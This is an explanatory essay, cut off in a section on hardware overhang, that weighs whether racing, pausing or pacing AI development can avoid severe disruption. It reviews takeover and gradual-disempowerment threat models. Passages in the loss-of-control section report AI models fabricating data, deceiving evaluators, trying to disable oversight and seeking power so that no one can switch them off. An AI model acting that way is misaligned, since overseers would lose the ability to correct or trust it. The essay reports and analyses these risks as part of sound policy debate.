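# Can the World Reach Advanced AI Without Severe Societal Disruption?

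## The question and the dilemma behind it

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year trying to build it. Supporters expect it to cure diseases and speed up economic growth. Many of them also warn that it could put many people out of work, make weapons easier to build and escape human control.

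According to one pessimistic argument, the world cannot reach advanced AI without severe societal disruption, because racing towards it would change too much too fast for societies to cope, stopping would also do serious damage, and there is no workable course in between. People who argue about the speed of AI development are often defending or attacking part of this argument without having agreed on what its terms mean.

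### The terms

Advanced AI covers both artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as skilled people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) finds the phrase "human-level AI" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. He defines AGI as AI that combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), each at the level of top human performance. This is a stricter standard than "skilled people". When he wrote in March 2025, a system might handle almost any subject but need constant human oversight, or act alone but only within a narrow field. The combination matters to him because it would let a machine replace a worker instead of assisting one.

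The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them. In a race, companies or states develop AI as fast as competition allows. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains why the commercial race is hard to leave. Every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them think a slowdown would be safer. Governments have a similar motive. According to Aguirre, they talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership while fearing that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage.

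A pause stops the training of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Using a finished model is a separate process, so a pause would leave today's chatbots running. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recalls a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months, and describes an October 2026 plan by more than two dozen researchers for a pause of about ten years. A halt is an internationally enforced pause with no set end.

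Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the word prominent in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses "capability restraint" as a general term for steering or holding back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

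An off-ramp is a feasible way to leave the race without causing severe disruption. Pauses, halts and pacing are all candidates, and the dispute is over whether any of them qualifies.

### How much disruption is severe

Nearly every important technology disrupts something. City Journal's *Should we pause AI* raises the question of how much disruption from job losses would be "safe", and on what timetable. Without some answer, two people can agree that AI will be "disruptive" while one imagines a bad recession and the other the end of democracy. A workable definition of severe disruption is harm to livelihoods, physical safety or self-government that is too large and too fast for existing institutions to absorb.

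There are two quite different historical yardsticks for damage to livelihoods. The United States in the 1930s is an example of a fast collapse. In 1933 one in four workers was unemployed, and non-farm payroll jobs had fallen by 24.3% in four years. By comparison, unemployment had reached 9.4% by May 2009, in a painful recession that left American institutions largely intact.

The Depression unemployment figures are less reliable than they look. The United States had no modern labour survey before 1940, so the economist Stanley Lebergott later estimated them from sparse census data, industry records and state reports. The Richmond Fed suggests that unemployment swung somewhat less than people generally believe. Darby, in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, found that the standard series counted people working in federal relief programmes as unemployed. Counting them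 as employed lowers the unemployment rate for 1934–41 by 4 to 7 percentage points. The Depression was still worse than an ordinary recession under either correction, but Darby's makes the recovery after 1933 look much stronger.

The disruption in early industrial Britain was slower. On the older and most widely used estimates, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Economic historians call this Engels' pause, and newer data suggest it was less severe. *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2022) confirms that what workers could buy with their pay grew more slowly than output per worker. But labour's share of national income changed little, because wages measured against the prices of the goods that workers produced roughly kept pace with productivity. The long squeeze on living standards is therefore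 well supported, but the claim that employers took a growing share of income is weaker.

Darby's point about relief workers also applies to AI. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario. Employment is far worse than in 1933, but people receive an income from a "citizens' dividend" and their material needs are more than met. A measure of livelihoods therefore has to include income and security as well as employment, because judged by jobs alone, this scenario would look like a catastrophe even though people have become richer.

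Physical safety is harder to measure, although deaths and damage are the obvious things to count. *Keep The Future Human* lists dangers including self-replicating software that disrupts information systems worldwide, and AI that helps terrorists and hostile states with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Amodei estimates that a swarm of misaligned AI agents that took over much of the internet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A reasonable threshold for severe disruption is the point at which hospitals, emergency services and network operators can no longer contain the harm and restore normal life.

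The tests of self-government are whether voters can still replace the people in charge and whether courts and legislatures can still overrule whoever owns the most powerful AI. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) rejects a future controlled by AI or a small unelected group, even if people are materially well off.

How much of any harm institutions can absorb depends on how fast it arrives. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes an "absorption test", under which AI resembles earlier technologies if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and probably does not if change overwhelms them within months. The test is rough, but it usefully separates the two historical cases, since the American collapse took four years and the British squeeze sixty. A shock that caused as much damage as either in a single year would therefore be outside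 the experience of any institution now operating.

### The argument in premises

With those terms in place, the pessimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. If companies and states keep racing to advanced AI, severe disruption follows.
2. If they pause or halt, severe disruption follows as well.
3. There is no third course that is feasible and free of severe disruption.

Therefore every path is severely disruptive.

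Nobody has made this exact argument. It combines claims from several people, some of whom reject its conclusion. Much of premise 1 comes from Aguirre, who holds that racing makes large-scale risks to society nearly inevitable unless someone interrupts the race, even if the AI stays under control. Several separate claims support premise 2. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to scare off investors and cause an "AI winter", a long slump from which development would struggle to restart. *AI pause will likely backfire*, from a debate about pausing, claims that enforcing a ban would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Amodei says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

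*Being Against Handoverism* criticizes plans that end with AI systems in charge, but it also says the alternatives are either worse or too unstable to last, which is close to premise 3. It makes one exception, not building superintelligence at all, so it does not belong with the pessimists.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Its weak point is premise 2, where "severe disruption" must mean the same thing as in premise 1, and some common objections to a pause don't meet that definition. Delaying a cure by ten years would be a terrible loss to the people who needed it, but it would not break any existing institution. To support premise 2, a critic has to show that a pause would cause an economic crash, coercive enforcement that destroys self-government, or a dangerous shift of power to states that kept going. Lost benefits may still be a good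 reason to oppose a pause, but that is a different argument, which weighs the harms of pausing against the harms of continuing.

People who expect society to adjust deny premise 1. Makrehchi reviews upheavals from the printing press to nuclear weapons and finds that societies eventually governed each one through new norms and institutions. But he denies the premise only in part. He expects AI to displace workers before most people benefit, and he thinks its effects will be governable in the typical case, with a small chance of something unprecedented.

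Those who want to stop accept premise 1 and deny premise 2, or at least deny that the harm from stopping is comparable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risk from AI, argues in the *Summary* of its 2025 governance research that the only way to avoid an unacceptable level of catastrophic harm is to build an "off switch" and then probably use it. The switch would be the ability to monitor and restrict AI development. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, some of the researchers behind the ten-year plan challenge premise 2 more directly. Under their proposal, factories would switch to making chips that can run approved models but cannot practically train new ones, so economies would keep the benefits of existing AI.

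Premise 3 has two kinds of opponents. Aguirre would close off AGI and superintelligence and instead build "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He concedes that these tools would still be highly disruptive but thinks governments can manage the risks. Amodei wants to keep developing more capable systems at a controlled pace, which he describes as a middle way between not building and building recklessly. Any middle course has to protect self-government as well as safety, and *It's 2030 and we fucked up* raises concerns about interventions that reduce competition among AI providers or restrict advanced AI to a few.

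Others come close to accepting the conclusion and ask which path does the least harm, but they disagree on the answer. The AI Futures Project calls its own proposal the "least bad plan" it knows of, and Kokotajlo expects massive social disruption even if governments carry it out. wolajacy also sees danger on every side but draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the world should go ahead now while it has the momentum, because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

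### Possible, likely and best

Whether a path is possible, whether anyone is likely to take it, and whether it is better than the alternatives are separate questions, but debaters often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. In November 2026, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. These mostly concern whether a pause is desirable. Whether it is feasible depends on other evidence, such as whether inspectors can find and count the chips.

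*AI 2040*, for example, considers a verified deal between the United States and China technically possible but puts the chance that it happens at 5 to 20%. Even with a deal, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply only about a 4 to 17% chance that the world gets the deal and avoids catastrophe. He still recommends the deal because he considers every alternative worse. These are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of similar cases, but they don't contradict each other.

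A draft treaty faces the same gap between what could work and what governments will do. *Part 2* of Amodei's essay leaves room for international coordination, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a much stricter scheme that would limit the scale of training and track AI chips. Its drafters believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist.

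This affects how much it matters if premise 3 is refuted. A single feasible off-ramp would make the premise false even if no government ever used it, and the world could still be severely disrupted. An improbable path may still be worth working for, since political effort can change the odds. Whether it is depends partly on the consequences of a failed attempt. Kokotajlo points out that if a deal collapsed after some years, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, unless the parties had agreed in advance to destroy the data centres built in the meantime.

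## The case that racing ahead leads to severe disruption

People who see the race itself as the danger describe two ways it could end in severe disruption. In the sudden one, AI systems take over AI research and capabilities jump within months. People then lose control of the systems, a small group uses them to seize power, or a frightened state starts a war. In the gradual one, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another to AI until institutions no longer need people and stop serving them. This could happen even if AI progress is steady and unspectacular, and safeguards against a rogue machine would do little to prevent it.

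### How AI research could feed on itself

The sudden route begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do better research. If this loop speeds up enough, it becomes an intelligence explosion.

One of the most detailed accounts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario that includes numerical estimates. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, that trains its models above all to be good at AI research so that it can beat its American and Chinese rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive, though they have since pushed the dates back.

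They track the speed-up with a "progress multiplier". AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. They apply the multiplier only to algorithms, which they credit with about half of current progress. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier already accounts for the time experiments take to run.

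In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 3 in January 2027, when a new model is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. By March its successor writes code better than any human, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. Together they do as much as 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. The multiplier still rises only to 4, because other parts of the work become bottlenecks and extra programming helps less and less. OpenBrain then uses its automated programmers to build exercises that teach the model its weaker skills, such as judging which experiments are worth running. By the middle of 2027 the multiplier is 10, and a superhuman AI researcher follows.

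One training method in the scenario illustrates the loop. The company lets a model think for a long time, or runs many copies and keeps only the best answers. This is slow and takes a lot of computing power, but the answers are better than the model's usual ones. The company then trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly and with less computing power, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned the board game Go in roughly this way. Go suits the method because a program can always determine who won, and answers to mathematics and coding problems can often be checked too. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 models will also judge less clear-cut work, such as research, well enough for the method to work there.

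An explosion of this kind would eventually end. In one hypothetical case, ordinary researchers would halve the cost of training a given model every year and run out of improvements after five to ten years, when the cost would be between a thirtieth and a thousandth of what it was. AI researchers with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limit in 18 to 37 days. Governments would have about a month to deal with changes that would otherwise have taken up to a decade.

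Reaching a multiplier like that is the hardest part. In the scenario, a vast new workforce of superhuman programmers raises the research speed multiplier by only a third, from 3 to 4. If good ideas become harder to find faster than AI researchers improve, the loop slows down. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points to evidence that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. It adds that better algorithms might escape this limit for a while, but nobody knows for how long. The scenario allows that events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than it describes. Even at the slow end, AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything in about five years, which would give school systems and legislatures little time to adjust.

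### Losing control of the systems

If the loop does take off, the company has to make sure that each new model has acceptable goals, a task researchers call alignment, while the models are becoming more capable than the people who check them. OpenBrain's researchers need several days to double-check what their model does in one day. Early in its training, the model sometimes fabricates data. It does so less often as training continues, but the researchers can't look inside it to tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. OpenBrain carries on anyway, because its methods seem to work well enough and the doubters can't prove otherwise.

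Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* that AI developers can produce a more powerful model without understanding it any better, because they grow their systems through training instead of designing them part by part. Engineers who build a better aeroplane, by contrast, generally come to understand flight better. He also expects such models to seek power whatever their goals are. A system told to make money or reduce pollution will do better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, much as companies pursuing profit often acquire political influence. When he wrote in 2025, models had already deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight in tests.

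Aguirre thinks superintelligence would be impossible to control, even in principle. He compares people trying to control it to a chief executive whose staff works a hundred times faster than he does, and then to a fern trying to run General Motors. He supports the comparison with Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller needs as many adjustable settings as the thing it controls has ways of behaving. He concedes that the formal results are less thorough than proofs in pure mathematics. They are also mainly an argument that people couldn't supervise a superintelligence in detail. A system that reliably cared about people might treat them well without supervision, so his case also depends on the claim that nobody knows how to build one.

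Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers learn most from powerful models, both by studying them and by using them as assistants, so slower development would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more dangerous one arrives. Much safety work also consists of tests for whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, and these are of little use to a company that would lose too much by stopping.

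*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the race ending, the AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

### Power for a few, or a war to prevent it

*AI 2027* recommends neither of its two endings, though the slowdown ending is the hopeful one. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the two outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Avoiding extinction would therefore not be enough to avoid severe disruption, because people who could no longer remove their rulers would have lost self-government.

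The fear of concentrated power depends on the idea that the winner of the race would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that has today's systems but not a rival that is only one step behind. The leader would have to get far ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models. AI companies were generally thought in 2025 to be at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five can withstand the most determined attacks by states. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy OpenBrain's best model in under two hours. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap again, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of the systems it would need to dominate others.

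These doubts make lasting rule by the winner less likely, but they reduce the danger of war much less, because a state may attack if it merely believes its rival is about to gain such an advantage. Aguirre sees four ways for a race to end: the parties could stop it by agreement or outside force, one side could win and stop the others, they could destroy each other's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks any attempt to win would look to the other side like a plan to disarm it permanently, and that the other side would start by sabotaging training runs or chip factories. Neither side could then safely stop there. The scenario follows the same logic. After the theft, the American president orders cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. They do little immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

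Nuclear weapons make this more dangerous. Peace between nuclear powers depends partly on each being able to strike back after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how AI could weaken that ability by finding hidden submarines and missiles, or by guiding swarms of autonomous weapons against command centres. Even a mistaken belief that a rival can do this would push leaders to put their forces on higher alert. AI would also give leaders less time to make military decisions and to call each other on the hotline.

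The usual explanation for why a state would race despite the danger is the prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs, which only rank the outcomes, to reflect the dangers of a race and the doubtful value of winning.

| What happens | Payoff to the state, in the usual argument for racing | Payoff after the revision |
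|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

After the revision, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better to race if its rival races. On these numbers, racing is never the worse choice. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on a claim that isn't in the table, that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. The paper also suggests that extinction might be worse than domination by a rival. In that case the payoff when both race would fall below zero, and holding back would be better even against a rival that races. Aguirre believes something like this happened late in the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow accepted that neither could win a nuclear war and began to reduce their arsenals.

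History also offers some reassurance about preventive war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s to stop it from building an atomic bomb, even though it stood to lose its nuclear monopoly. A government would have to be very sure that a nuclear-armed rival was close to a breakthrough before bombing its data centres. That need for certainty is the weakest point in the argument that racing leads to war, whereas the takeover and domination scenarios depend more on an intelligence explosion, which may stall.

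### Disempowerment without a takeover

Solving the alignment problem would remove only part of this danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five risks that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Only one of them, takeover by misaligned AI, depends on the systems having the wrong goals. The others are misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems.

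*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of the gradual transfer. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve human interests reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them by being needed, since no factory, army or tax office has ever run without human workers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

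Businesses make what workers want because workers have wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Thousands of strangers grow, ship and brew a person's coffee because he can pay them, and he can pay them because somebody pays him for his own work. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what workers want. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose customers to quicker, cheaper competitors. Human work could decline even before AI was ready to replace it, because students would avoid training for jobs they expected to disappear and employers would stop paying to train them.

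Good wages in the early years of automation would be poor evidence of safety. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages first rise as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. They describe two possible outcomes after that. In relative disempowerment, people might grow richer while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, the worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities.

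Culture has similarly depended on people to carry it, so beliefs and customs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on material themselves, so ideas could in principle spread without benefiting any human. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users shared its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the coverage ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models, including ones from other companies, adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and people noticed the problem and corrected it. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it.

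The most worrying part of the argument is political. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and grant them rights. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and tend to be less responsive to everyone else. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers might become less responsive too. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may overthrow a ruler who goes too far. Automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it started.

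Kulveit and colleagues argue that when voters use one of these systems, the state, to protect people from another, the economy, they can shift the weakness elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves poverty, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their work. The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040* would create the same dependence, so people would need some other way to keep their influence over the government that pays it.

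Severe disruption could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company might automate its accounts department, a tax office might automate its audits, an army might replace its guards, and a lonely man might talk to a patient AI companion every evening. Each choice would make sense to the person making it, but together these choices would remove the reasons institutions had to pay attention to people. Aguirre points out that the usual safeguards wouldn't help. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb will still replace a worker, because the provider permits that use and profits from it.

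*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar view by tracing a pathway from capable AI to its widespread use, then to the loss of paid work, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. No single actor is to blame, and nobody intends harm. Most of the prevention would therefore have to come late in the pathway, through rules on how society adopts AI and guarantees that people's basic needs are met. Governments are mainly responsible for both. A slower race between laboratories would give them more time to act, but companies would still have the same reasons to automate.

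### Harms that pile up

Gradual disempowerment could end in a society that runs smoothly without much human influence. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different slow process, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover until a further shock causes a collapse that it cannot reverse. She calls this kind of catastrophe "accumulative", in contrast to "decisive" ones such as a takeover by superintelligence.

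Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, which studies how trouble spreads between connected parts. A disturbance begins in one part, grows as other parts react to it, and may push the whole system past a tipping point. For example, a small trading error can set off a chain of automated sales, and one failed power station can bring down a grid. Kasirzadeh applies the same reasoning to economic, political and military systems. If these systems had already weakened one another, a shock that each could survive alone might be too much for all three.

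Kasirzadeh's main illustration is an imagined world in 2040 where fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread in democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Most of these problems are familiar from debates about AI ethics, but she argues that they could become catastrophic in combination, so people who worry about today's abuses and people who worry about extinction may be looking at different stages of the same process.

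The scenario is a thought experiment, and its figure for lost jobs is assumed rather than forecast. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the tipping point lies. This makes the hypothesis hard to test in advance, because a society that has absorbed ten shocks might be close to collapse or might have become good at absorbing them.

### Would people let it happen?

Both gradual accounts depend heavily on how people respond as they lose influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out most of that response. In his view, they describe only feedback that makes matters worse and give little weight to negative feedback, in which growing harm provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it, so they picture a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition.

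Jedlička has good historical reason to expect opposition. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34. He acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, but thinks today's threatened workers may organize better because many are highly skilled. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI, and other opponents have staged hunger strikes or tried to poison training data. He can imagine politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

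He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has stronger job protection and social security than the United States, which may help it absorb the loss of work, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI. Different countries would adopt the technology at different speeds and could learn from each other's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country that keeps people in charge of its economy and defence may fall behind one that doesn't. The protection offered by this diversity therefore depends on how intense competition between states becomes.

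Jedlička overstates how passive the people in these accounts are. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, which is the opposite of what Jedlička hopes resistance will achieve. Her diagram of accumulating harm also allows for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolution, and argue that automation would weaken all of them. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers, and a mass protest can bring down a government whose soldiers might change sides. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, because resistance has a good chance while people are still needed, but a much poorer one if most people wait to resist until their own jobs have gone.

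Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". Writers on AI usually use "singularity" for a technical threshold beyond which machines improve too fast for anyone to predict the results. He uses his term for a break in society caused by the expectation of that threshold. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people or governments become convinced that superintelligence is near, their reaction could change the course of AI development before any such system exists, and might even prevent one from being built. The preventive war that Aguirre fears would be an example, since a state could start it because of a false alarm.

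The negative feedback Jedlička describes makes permanent, worldwide disempowerment less likely, because that outcome requires nearly every society to fail to correct its course for a long time. Severe disruption could still happen, because it requires much less. If early protests lead to laws that protect incomes and keep people in important roles, the feedback will have prevented the harm. If governments ignore or suppress the protests, the result could be a revolt or civil conflict, which would itself be severe disruption. Jedlička thinks suppression might leave the existing order stronger for decades. He also accepts that society could drift toward disempowerment for years before unrest breaks out with little warning, and that an AI takeover remains possible regardless.

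The weakest step in the gradual route is from people losing their economic value to people losing political control. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they keep their property and their votes, and politicians court them. The evidence from oil states is suggestive but incomplete. Norway is rich in oil and still a stable democracy, but it also relies on its citizens' taxes and work, so it does not show what happens when a state needs neither. No known country has been in that position. If the change took several decades, voters would have many elections in which to secure their position, provided they recognized the danger while their votes still had influence.

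## The case that a pause would be disruptive or too costly

Someone can accept that racing is dangerous and still think stopping would be worse. Opponents of a pause expect people to die waiting for cures that advanced AI could have found. They also fear that progress held back for years would then come in one dangerous jump, that a world economy dependent on AI investment would slump, and that a long ban would require more surveillance than a free society should accept. Lost cures are a reason to continue development, but they are not severe disruption. A jump in capabilities, a deep slump or oppressive enforcement would directly support premise 2.

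### The cost of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. The patient may die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. His argument surprised many readers because he had warned about human extinction for more than two decades.

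His simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, since worldwide life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom then supposes that better medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate an average life would last around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everybody immediately, it raises life expectancy when

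(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Someone who cared only about expected years of life should therefore prefer a launch at any risk below 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the break-even risk would drop to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good.

Most proposals are for a delay, so Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth waiting. He assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while ordinary causes kill about 2.5% of people each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, but the risk of dying during that year nearly cancels the gain, and the best delay is only eight months. If the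 risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, the first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10% for the same risk of dying, so a much longer wait makes sense.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
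|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also shortens the wait because researchers soon finish most of the useful work.

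Bostrom's equations imply that people should stop waiting to launch advanced AI once the risk that it kills everybody has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and r measures how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. Anyone who followed the model would then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everybody, because the harm from ordinary deaths during further waiting would outweigh the gain in safety.

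Other assumptions can greatly change the best launch date. In the basic model, an immediate launch is best if the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year. If people also value each future year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is twice as good as well, an immediate launch is best again.

Bostrom's richer models separate the years before anyone can build AGI from the period when a system exists but its developers have not yet released it at scale. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it as an assistant. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often 1.3 years, the combined length he assumes for the two fast periods. The finding that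 a short, late pause is best therefore depends on a guess about when safety research will be most productive.

If governments could also speed up progress towards AGI, doing so would often be the best plan in the model. In one case AGI is ten years away, the initial risk is 20%, and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 8.7 years. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also adds safety tests to the model, so that the launch date depends on the results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

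The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. To keep the mathematics simple, Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which implies an average of 40 remaining years. That average is realistic, but most of the deaths lie decades ahead. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population.

The assumed death rate makes a large difference to whether a ten-year pause, like the one researchers proposed in October 2026, would be worthwhile. At the model's rate, 22% of people now alive would die during the pause, so it would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of catastrophe from, say, 30% to about 11%. At the present rate, about 8% would die, and cutting the risk to about 25% would be enough.

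A deeper objection is that the calculation counts only people alive now. In the model, a 19% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 19% of the population. Losing 19% of the population would be the worst disaster in history, but humanity would survive it, while a 19% chance that everyone dies could end human history. The two are very different for anyone who cares about future generations.

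In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom adds that Bostrom ignores much of what living people want. He thinks most people would not accept a 20% risk of an AI apocalypse, and perhaps not even a 1% risk, for a chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

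Bostrom replied to similar criticism in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks that counting only existing people may be one part of a better view, though he does not claim that it is the correct view. He points out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. He also thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people want an earlier one for their parents.

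Those replies show that Bostrom's viewpoint is worth studying, but they don't make it a sufficient basis for policy. He says his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. Its most useful result is that even someone who ignores future generations has reason to want a short pause when the risk is substantial and safety research is making progress.

### A jump after the pause

Bostrom's delays make sense only if the risk falls while developers wait. But a pause could increase the risk, because hardware and ideas might keep improving while the law stopped companies from using them to train better models. This unused progress is called an overhang.

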